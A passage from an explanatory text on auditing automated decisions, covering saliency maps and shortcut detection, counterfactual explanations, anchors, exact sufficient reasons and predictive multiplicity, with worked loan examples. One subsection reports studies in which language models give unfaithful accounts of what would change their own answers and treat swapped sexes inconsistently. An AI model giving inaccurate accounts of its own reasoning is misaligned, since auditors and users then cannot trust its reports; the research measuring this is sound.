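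The maps highlighted the tag when the researchers used images containing it. They were much less reliable for the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The maps also highlighted tags in networks that didn't rely on them. On photographs of dogs, plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly more closely in sound networks (0.76 on a scale of visual similarity) than in faulty ones (0.71).

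In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been warned about possible cues didn't clearly reject the faulty model, whichever method they used. Among those who had been warned, the only ones who clearly rejected it used a different technique, which tests a concept the user names in advance. This helps explain why the earlier experiment with wolves and snow went so well, since anyone can recognise snow in a photograph.

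*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some methods may detect unknown cues. It compares explanations from faulty models with those from sound ones. The hand X-ray results do not rule this out, because three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of network on images without the tag. But an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model to compare it with.

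More recent work measures how strongly attributions respond to a fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the corner of training photographs of dogs, varying the proportion of photographs with the square from none to all. As the square became more common, a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether a method gives real objects less credit as the classifier comes to depend on a planted block of colour.

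*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) offers an alternative to judging attribution maps by eye. It divides images into regions, ranks the regions by attribution and tests statistically how the rankings correlate across three models. This gives an auditor a result for the whole dataset instead of an impression from a few pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also looks for shortcuts across a dataset, but starts from sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows. Confirming a suspected shortcut is still much easier than finding an unsuspected one.

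All of these experiments used images. A loan model's features have names, so an auditor can at least read through the list. But a combination of features that acts as a proxy for ethnicity is not on that list, and could be as easy to miss as the blur.

### Uses that survive

Attributions are reliable for a simple linear scorecard, because neither impossibility result applies to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the inputs of a smooth model, but a borrower rarely wants to know the effect of a change as small as one more euro of income.

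In more complex models, an attribution can still divide the difference between the model's outputs for an applicant and a stated reference among the input features. A lender can use this to select reasons for a refusal notice if it discloses and justifies the reference and checks that the reasons still hold under reasonable alternative references. The lender shouldn't present the attributions as advice on what to change.

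In a model with 315 features, such as Rotterdam's, a ranking can still save an investigator a lot of time by suggesting which features to test first. A high score for address would be a reason to change the address and rerun the model, for both the complainant and other people, to see whether the result changes. But a low score doesn't justify skipping a feature such as sex or age, because a feature can score zero and still affect decisions.

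The same check works for images. Without attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues established that their networks relied on the hospital tag. They added the tag to images that a network had placed in other age groups, and counted the network as faulty if more than 85 percent of those images moved to the age group that the tag was associated with.

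## How decision-boundary explanations work

The most reliable check on a feature attribution is to change the input and run the model again. To find a counterfactual explanation, a program does this systematically, searching for an input close to the original that gets the other outcome. To find a sufficient reason, a program holds some of the person's features fixed and checks whether the outcome stays the same however the others change.

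### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a borrower who earned £30,000 and would have got a loan with £45,000. They find such statements by turning model training around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the model gives the wanted output. For a person with features x and a wanted output y′, the counterfactual x′ solves:

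min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the penalty for missing the wanted output, y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the person's real features. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′.

The program follows gradients, so it can stop at an input that is better than similar inputs but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

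Anyone with black-box access can confirm a counterfactual by running the model on it once, but proving that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder. Gradients don't help with decision trees, so an auditor of Rotterdam's model would have to try changing features one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. Even with only one alternative value for each of the 315 features, there are 49,455 pairs and about 5.2 million triples to test.

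### What counts as close

The answer depends heavily on the distance measure. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short of approval, and each extra €1,000 adds 2 points if it is income and 1 point if it is savings. Three reasonable measures give three different counterfactuals:

| Distance measure | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Sum of the squared changes | €4,000 more income and €2,000 more savings |
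| Sum of the changes | €5,000 more income |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's typical variation (here €10,000 for income and €30,000 for savings) | €10,000 more savings |

If the program measures distance by squaring the change to each feature, one large change adds more distance than several small changes with the same total, so the program spreads the change over several features. The result is closer in a straight line, but the person has to change several things instead of one. Adding up the sizes of the changes without squaring them tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

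Wachter and colleagues recommend the measure in the last row as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between people's values for feature k and the feature's median. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much, even if it is hard to achieve. Savings vary a lot from person to person, so an extra €10,000 can count as a small change for someone who would struggle to save it.

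Researchers tried different distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, a program searched for the closest set of inputs that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distance, it gave one Black student a race of −0.3, although the data had only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the program raised a white student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. Grade averages span a small range of numbers, so even a large change in one added little to the distance.

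With the recommended measure, no counterfactual changed a student's grade average, and that white student's counterfactual was an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. The counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change race, even though they came from the same network, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that the model ignores it.

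### Making the result usable

A counterfactual should describe someone who could exist. Researchers who attack image classifiers search for barely visible changes that make a network mislabel a picture. The altered pictures are mathematically counterfactuals, but they seem to lie just outside the range of real images, so they explain little. For tabular data, a program can keep each feature within the range found in the training data and allow only whole values for yes/no features. That still permits impossible combinations, such as monthly and annual incomes that don't match. Stricter methods search only regions where the data contain similar people. Restricting the search can never produce a closer counterfactual and usually produces a more distant one.

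Recourse also requires changes the person can make. A search for advice should hold age fixed, or let it only increase, and should never suggest a different ethnicity. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to let such features vary, because a search that holds race fixed can't reveal that race mattered. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer and Buszydlik, 2026) builds the requirements for recourse into the model instead of the search. It uses counterfactuals during training to push the model towards decisions whose counterfactuals are plausible and respect limits on which features can change.

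Features also affect one another. Suppose a lender's model uses income and years in the current job, and a search finds that a refused applicant would be approved with €5,000 more income. She gets the extra money by changing employers, which resets her years in the job to zero, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was right about what the model would do if only her income changed, but changing employers changed both features.

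Wachter and colleagues deliberately assume that features can change independently. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and explain, and that an important use of counterfactuals is helping people find errors in their data. If a bank recorded an applicant's income wrongly, correcting it wouldn't change her years in the job. The assumption is therefore reasonable for finding data errors, but risky for advising people on what to do next.

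### Anchors: sufficient reasons by sampling

LIME's developers later proposed a method that looks for sufficient reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, search for a short rule that almost fixes the model's output, such as "credit score of 649 or less" for a prediction that a loan will go bad. They keep the features that satisfy the rule, draw the rest from other records, and count how often the output stays the same. For a person x and rule A, this share is the rule's precision, and the rule is an anchor if

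P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly drawn case and τ is 0.95 in their experiments. The program sees only a sample, so it keeps drawing cases until it is confident that the true precision reaches the threshold. They allowed a 5 percent chance of error. The guarantee is thus that the rule probably holds for at least 95 percent of cases drawn in the same way.

The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising rules at each step. If several rules qualify, it picks the one with the largest coverage (the share of cases the rule applies to). Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes and needed only black-box access to the model.

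On new cases from three tabular datasets, with three kinds of model each, the anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 percent, so they were reliable where they applied. Their coverage was only 1.1 to 28.6 percent, which means most anchors did not apply to most people.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. For a model that predicted incomes, students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89 percent of the questions and got 68 percent of those right. Students who had seen one anchor answered 43 percent and got all of those right. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate on this model, at 90 percent for LIME and 87 percent for anchors. On a model that predicted rearrest, accuracy after two explanations was 96 percent for anchors and 73 percent for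 LIME.

Anchors work badly for people close to the decision boundary. The income model gave one man a 57 percent chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age, job and marital status. The rule is correct but applies to hardly anyone else. This is a serious drawback for auditors, because the refusals people dispute are often the ones close to the boundary.

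The 5 percent of exceptions can matter too. Suppose the toy lender uses rule A, and only 4 percent of applicants without savings have both an adequate income and a clean record. "She has no savings" then has a precision of 96 percent and counts as an anchor. Yet the refused applicant has an adequate income, so she could have got the loan without savings if her record had been clean.

### Exact sufficient reasons

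Logicians call an exact sufficient reason a prime implicant. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines it as a set of feature values such that every possible input with those values gets the same outcome, and no smaller part of the set guarantees that outcome. With yes/no features, every decision has at least one such reason. The person's complete record always fixes the outcome, and we can drop features from it until dropping another would allow a different outcome.

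*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) computes these reasons with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. The analyst writes the whole model as constraints and asks whether any input has the chosen feature values but a different outcome. If the solver proves that none does, the chosen values guarantee the outcome. The analyst can start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time, restoring any whose release lets the outcome change, which takes 315 questions for a model with 315 features.

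The result contains nothing unnecessary, but releasing the features in another order can lead to a shorter reason. Finding the shortest one is far harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for neural networks this problem is NP-complete even if the remaining features can take only one set of comparison values, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A solver can take a very long time to answer even a single question about a large network.

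The solver also needs the weights, because it reasons about the model without running it on examples. An auditor who has the weights can test an anchor by using a solver to search for an exception, then add conditions to the rule if the solver finds one. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) proposes combining quick guesses with exact checks in this way.

### The toy lender's boundary

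For the refused applicant, who has an adequate income but a blemished payment record and no savings, we can find every explanation by hand:

| | Smallest counterfactuals | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: approve when 2I + R + S exceeds 2.5 | A clean record; or savings | Blemished record and no savings together |
| Rule B: approve when I + R + S exceeds 2.5 | A clean record and savings together | Blemished record; or no savings |

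Under rule A, either improvement brings her total to 3, so there are two counterfactuals. A blemished record and a lack of savings together guarantee refusal, but neither does so alone, because someone with an adequate income and either savings or a clean record gets the loan.

Under rule B, one improvement brings her total to only 2, so she needs both. Either bad mark alone now guarantees refusal.

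A sufficient reason for refusing a loan must include at least one feature from every counterfactual. If it missed one, the applicant could make that counterfactual's changes and be approved while the reason still held, so the reason would not guarantee refusal. Likewise, every counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason. An auditor who has all the minimal counterfactuals can therefore work out all the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

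Her counterfactuals also distinguish rule A from rule B, which her Shapley scores did not do when the reference was an applicant with all three good marks.

A single item from either list can still mislead her. Under rule B, "we refused you because of your payment record" is a true sufficient reason, but if she clears her record, the lender will refuse her again because she has no savings. Under rule A, "you needed a clean record" leaves out that savings would also have been enough.

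### Too many answers, and answers that expire

The lists can be very long. Suppose a lender asks 20 yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least 10 good answers, and an applicant with none is refused. Changing any 10 of her answers to good ones would get her approved, so there are 184,756 smallest counterfactuals. Any 11 of her bad answers guarantee refusal whatever the other nine are, so there are 167,960 minimal sufficient reasons.

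Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen for their circumstances. Someone who can't quickly repair her payment record may be able to save more money instead. Choosing counterfactuals this way is sensible for recourse, but an organisation could abuse its control over which ones to give. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking for every change to a single feature that would have reversed the decision. That list is short enough to check completely when each feature has few possible values, although it would be empty for the applicant with 20 bad answers.

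The program's settings also affect which counterfactual it finds. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, note that many methods balance several goals, such as closeness and variety, and that changing the weights on these goals can change the result dramatically. An auditor therefore needs to know the counterfactual, the distance measure and the settings, and should repeat the search with other reasonable choices.

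Retraining a model can invalidate a counterfactual. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to raise her income by 10,000. She does so and reapplies, but the lender has since retrained its model and refuses her again. An algorithm called ROAR addresses this by looking for counterfactuals that still work after the worst change to the model's weights within a stated limit. It alternates between finding the most damaging change and finding an input that still gets the desired decision after it.

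In the toy example, suppose the weight on income might fall from 2 to 1, which would turn rule A into rule B. The ordinary counterfactual, a clean record, would then fail. The robust one, a clean record and savings, works under both rules but requires twice as much change from her. Mishra and colleagues report the same trade-off for ROAR and a related method, which both produced counterfactuals that were more durable but somewhat farther from the original. Counterfactuals that resemble real people's data are also more likely to survive retraining.

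Someone contesting a past decision doesn't have this problem if the lender kept the old model, because she needs to know what that version would have done on the day of the decision.

A solver computing an exact sufficient reason can find exceptions among inputs that no real person could have. Unless the analyst adds constraints that forbid such inputs, the reason needs extra conditions to rule out those exceptions.

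### Can language models describe their own boundaries?

An auditor can ask a language model what would have changed its answer, but the reply may be unreliable. An early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that reliability varied with the model and the dataset. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in which they could find the closest counterfactual for every case.

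Researchers built three small datasets, each containing every combination of values for two to four features, with between 1,600 and 1,936 cases each. Seven models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Because the researchers had each model's answer for every possible case, they knew its complete decision boundary. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its own answer would change, and submitted the altered case in a fresh conversation.

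With no further instructions, the models usually produced counterfactuals that changed their answers, but they altered the inputs far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in changing its answer every time on all three datasets. But when it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, 46 percent of the time it chose the largest house available, which had five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. A buyer learns almost nothing about the boundary from such a counterfactual. Averaged over models and datasets, only 2.9 percent of the counterfactuals were the closest possible to the original input.

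When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models mostly suggested changes that were too small. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 percent. The share of exact answers rose to 14.9 percent, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset. The pattern was much the same when the researchers tested one model with twenty rewordings of the prompts and three other distance measures.

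In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four cases, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Unstable answers don't explain them either, because 91 percent of one model's failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The researchers read 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, in which it never tried to predict its own answer and reasoned as if some other system would judge the altered case. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but an auditor can reuse the test.

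*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on text with ten models of different sizes. Each model classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse its own answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The largest models averaged between 87 and 94 percent, depending on the task and model family.

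That result looks much better, but the task was easier. The researchers measured how close each edit was to the original text, but had no way to find the closest edit that would have worked. A model can reverse its verdict on a film by replacing every negative word, but this doesn't show which word mattered. In a variant, the models first listed the words behind their answer and then changed only those. These edits more often matched the words that human readers had marked, but they weren't consistently better at reversing the answer. An auditor who chose edits by how sensible they looked would therefore not reliably have chosen the ones that worked.

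Ordinary written explanations carry some information about the decision boundary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real data. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case with and without the explanation of the first. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors, but between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle that one shouldn't take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

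Training may help models predict whether editing a prompt would change their behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in other models and test possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained two models on thousands of such results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

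Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their answers than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on explanations of their original behaviour continued to track their own behaviour as it changed. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained one small model to predict another, it did as well as the other model did at predicting itself. An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, because running the edited prompt gives the answer directly. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent cost about $1 to $2.

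## What each kind of explanation can establish in an audit

The refused applicant's attribution scores have the same signs and ranking under both of the toy lender's rules. Only her counterfactuals show that she needs one improvement to get the loan under rule A and two under rule B.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a similar pair of examples. They also show that the feature with the largest attribution may have no effect on the decision. Suppose a system calculates a score from three yes/no features and acts if the score is at least 1:

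score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

A₃ can't change any decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough to make the system act. Even so, A₃ looks most important by Shapley value. When all three features are present, the score is 22, and compared with a case where none is present, the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃.

Calculating the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly leaves out A₃. However, a system that acts only when A₁ and A₂ are both present has the same values. Reversing the decision requires removing both features in the original system but only one in the second.

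*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes giving each feature two scores. Necessity is how often changing only that feature reverses the outcome, and sufficiency is how far keeping it fixed prevents a reversal. The applicant's blemished record is necessary but not sufficient for her refusal under rule A, and sufficient but not necessary under rule B. The scores distinguish the rules because they are computed by searching for counterfactuals.

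Another hybrid scores each change in a counterfactual separately. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) gives the example of a card applicant who would be approved if he were 28 instead of 20 and earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. The higher salary accounts for 53.3 percent of the rise in his score and the higher age for 46.7 percent. He still needs both changes, but an auditor learns that age had almost as much effect as salary.

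Attributions can also direct an auditor to the wrong cases. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, used census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for passing a job screening. The test changed each person's sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups, and counted a decision as biased if the outcome changed. The share of a person's attribution that came from these features identified the biased decisions less well than guessing would, scoring 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

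The size of the change in the person's score did much better, at 0.963, but this is partly by construction, because a decision can reverse only if the score changes. The poor result for attribution shares is more informative. A candidate far below the threshold can have a large share of her attribution on sex and race and still fail without them.

### How many questions an auditor has to ask

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated how much explanations can shorten an audit. In their set-up, a respondent keeps the model secret. The auditor submits one input at a time, and the respondent returns the outcome and an explanation of an agreed type. The auditor stops when she can answer the audit question. The calculations assume that the respondent tells the truth.

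The auditor must decide whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as sex. Two inputs that differ only in that feature form a responsive pair if the model gives them different outcomes, and the model is sensitive to the feature if at least one responsive pair exists. If there are none, the auditor must always answer "no". If the share of responsive pairs is above a chosen level, she must answer "yes" with high probability.

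Without explanations, an auditor can test random pairs. If 1 percent of pairs are responsive, she needs to test 299 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

With counterfactuals, she needs one query if the model is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The shortest line from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In the earlier example, income was worth twice as many points as savings, and the closest counterfactual by squared distance was €4,000 more income and €2,000 more savings. If savings had no weight, the counterfactual would not have changed them.

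This shortcut depends on the distance measure. Without the squaring, the closest counterfactual in that example changed only income, so an auditor who applied the shortcut would wrongly conclude that the model ignores savings.

Anchors, rules under which the outcome is almost always the same, help the auditor less reliably. In the worst case, an anchor covers only copies of the input with every feature multiplied by the same positive number. For the linear classifiers that Yadav and colleagues analysed, the auditor could already infer those outcomes, so she needs about as many queries as without explanations, and that number grows with the number of features. More typical anchors cover a box around the input, and the auditor can treat points inside the box as already queried. On census data, this more than halved the number of queries needed to learn the model's weights to a given accuracy.

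For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the outcome. The auditor checks whether the feature is on the path, and if it isn't, she changes the input to reach another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees and found that it usually took far fewer:

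| Data and feature tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit defaults, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest types, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees used the feature, so the averages show only how long it takes to find that a tree uses it. To be sure that a tree doesn't use the feature, the auditor would have to explore every branch. Before reporting that sex affects decisions, she should also look for a responsive pair, because a tree can split on sex and still reach the same outcome for both men and women.

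The theorems about explanations cover only linear classifiers and single decision trees, so they don't apply to Rotterdam's 500-tree model or to a neural network. In the previous section's law-school example, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged even though the network's predictions depended on it. Even a correct finding that a model uses sex describes the whole model, so it doesn't show that sex affected the result for the person who complained.

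Counterfactuals are so efficient that they can expose the owner's model. The boundary of a linear classifier passes through the closest counterfactual, at a right angle to the line from the original input, so one answer reveals practically the whole approval rule. Huang and Grote would protect models by limiting the number of queries, but any limit that allows even one query would fail to protect a linear classifier. Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim about a model without revealing the model.

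### When an explanation conflicts with common sense

An auditor investigating an individual complaint needs to know whether the decision was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two kinds of correct decision:

- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about. The lender approves someone who would repay, or refuses someone who wouldn't.
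- A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the lender's threshold and the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's features.

If 85 percent of people with an applicant's features repay and the lender requires more than 90 percent, refusing her is epistemically correct. It is still normatively wrong if she would have repaid. The lender doesn't know the true probability, so its decision depends on the model's estimate and the data in her file, and either can be wrong.

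Many researchers hope to detect wrong decisions by finding explanations that conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the common-sense rule is right and prove what follows when an explanation conflicts with it.

A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. If that rule applies to the applicant and her counterfactual, the model is wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which.

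A LIME explanation can conflict with the rule that a higher income shouldn't make repayment less likely. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient and its linear model fits the audited model well enough, the audited model's estimated probability must be wrong for some inputs near the one being explained. This is even weaker evidence of a wrong decision, because an inaccurate probability can still be on the correct side of the threshold.

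An anchor can conflict with the rule that certain facts are enough for approval. Suppose an anchor predicts refusal with 95 percent precision, and 10 percent of similar cases fit both the anchor and the facts that should guarantee approval. At most 5 percent of similar cases fit the anchor but are approved, so the model must be wrongly refusing some people, though not necessarily the applicant.

That last result is weaker than it needs to be for some applicants. In the paper's counterexample, the person doesn't meet the conditions of the common-sense rule. If an applicant does meet them and the rule is right, the decision to refuse her is wrong, and she doesn't need an anchor to prove it.

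The counterexample for counterfactuals is more persuasive. Suppose a single feature x, between 0 and 1, equals the true probability of repayment. The lender's threshold is 0.5, so it should refuse everyone with x below 0.5. But its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. A very similar person at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved, but the lender should refuse both. (The paper uses 0.25, which is exactly on the model's cut-off.) The counterfactual has therefore exposed a real error in the second person's approval.

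Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar conflict in a decision tree trained on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, and it is hard to see why asking for more should help. The tree classified 68 percent of test cases correctly, and 70 percent of the borrowers in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The conflict is good evidence that the model is bad, but an auditor can't tell from it whether this applicant would have repaid.

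### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about the same person. This can happen when developers make different choices, some for good reasons and others arbitrarily, such as the random seed that starts the training.

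Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If approval is epistemically correct, 70 models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 percent are wrong:

share of models wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

The 30 percent is a lower limit on the chance that a model drawn at random from the lender's process gets her case wrong, assuming her data are accurate. It is not the chance that her refusal was wrong, because refusal may have been correct, in which case the lender used one of the 70 models that got it right. The limit can also be zero when every model is wrong, if all 100 learned the same mistake from the same data.

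*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, also distinguishes a prediction that could have been different from one that is incorrect. Disagreement between models still weakens the lender's defence, because the lender can't say that the data required a refusal and needs a reason other than accuracy for preferring its own model.

Models disagree more about some people than about others. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several measures of this, including the share of pairs of models that disagree about a person, which is 42 percent in this example. Another measure repeats the comparison on similar inputs. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that even when many equally good models exist, their predictions may agree far more often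 than worst-case calculations suggest.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes editing the predictions of accurate models so that they disagree less. That would make decisions less arbitrary, but it would also lower the limit in the formula without proving that the agreed answer is right. An auditor should therefore ask for the models' unedited predictions.

Incorrect data are stronger evidence against a refusal. If the applicant proves that her file is wrong, and the model approves her on the corrected data, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. Running the model on a corrected file is a counterfactual test, so one of their alternatives to standard explanations still uses counterfactuals. Here, though, the change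 comes from the applicant's documents rather than from a search for the nearest approval.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model doesn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of her essay. Yaojun's blood disorder, which made the link between his vegan diet and fatigue irrelevant, could be another example. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should use all the available evidence, and offer a proof that, with perfect models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

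The proof works only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 0.9 because a bad loan costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal. It approves a group in which 91 percent would repay, so 9 percent of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the group into equal halves with repayment rates of 97 and 85 percent. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 44 percent of its decisions are wrong. But the evidence still helps the lender by its own standard, because its average cost per decision falls from 0.81 to 0.56 times the cost of a wrong refusal.

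No lender has a model for every fact an applicant might mention. When no model covers a fact, the applicant has to explain why it matters, and someone has to judge whether it is enough to change the decision.

### Is an error nearby enough to start a review?

Freiesleben and colleagues call a nearby error a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. They are right that it can't justify reversing a decision, but some conflicts with common sense meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard, which requires only a serious possibility of error.

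A close counterfactual doesn't meet that standard by itself. Even a perfect model with a threshold of 0.5 refuses someone whose probability of repaying is 0.49 and approves someone at 0.51. If every close counterfactual triggered a review, the lender would have to review everyone just below the threshold. Some sharp differences are also justified, such as refusing a 17-year-old who can't legally sign the contract and approving an 18-year-old.

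A counterfactual in the wrong direction gives much better grounds for challenging a decision. If requesting a larger loan can't make someone a better risk, the German applicant's refusal and the approval for 38 more can't both be correct. The lender must then concede either that the refusal was wrong or that its model makes bad loans, unless it can use repayment records to show that people who borrow slightly more do repay more often. An auditor needs a review to find out which answer is true.

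An auditor who finds a LIME coefficient with the wrong sign should test that feature directly before any review begins. She can change the feature, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. If it does, she has a counterfactual in the wrong direction. If only the score changes, the wrong sign may be irrelevant to the complaint.

Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside, so their argument doesn't weaken counterfactuals as evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired either with one more year of experience or if he had been white. They argue that he can rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year is the smaller change by the employer's distance measure.

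### Choosing an explanation for the task

Proxies are harder to test than forbidden features because the auditor first has to find them. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) uses a second model that predicts a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the other features. The method generates counterfactuals for people the decision model refused and checks which changes also alter the predicted sex. If the changes that lead to approval also tend to make the second model predict "man", the auditor should investigate the features involved. They may still be legitimate, since a feature can be related to both sex and the ability to repay.

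Barach's method tests only features that the auditor has listed as protected or as proxies. Correcting the decisions it flagged narrowed the gap between groups but didn't close it, because features that Barach had classed as merit were also correlated with the protected ones.

Attributions are more useful for finding a fault that affects many people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares integrated gradients between groups to find the features that a credit model treats most differently. The paper warns that other attribution methods may give different results, and that experts have to choose which financial features make two applicants comparable. An auditor can use the comparison to choose which features to change, then test those changes on many applicants.

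Every explanation that helps an honest applicant can also help someone manipulate the model. Huang and Grote note that people who are already privileged find this easier, so more explanation could increase inequality. The other costs depend on the task:

| Audit task | Better explanation | What it misses | Side costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a forbidden feature | Counterfactuals that change only forbidden features, separately and together | Proxies | Many queries if there are several such features; answers reveal part of the model |
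| Reliance on a proxy | Attributions or counterfactuals to find suspects, then direct tests | Unsuspected combinations of features; whether the use is legitimate | The auditor needs sensitive data, such as sex or ethnicity |
| Error in one person's case | A counterfactual that uses her corrected data | Relevant facts that the model doesn't use | Staff must check documents; repeated queries can reveal the model |
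| Recourse | Several counterfactuals, limited to changes she can make | Whether the original decision was wrong; effects of one change on other features | Applicants may game the model; the lender may have to honour old advice after retraining |
| Systematic fault | Attributions across many decisions to choose what to test, then counterfactuals | Faults that don't stand out in the attributions; errors in the outcomes used for training | The auditor needs many people's records and many runs of the model |

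## When the audited organisation supplies the explanation

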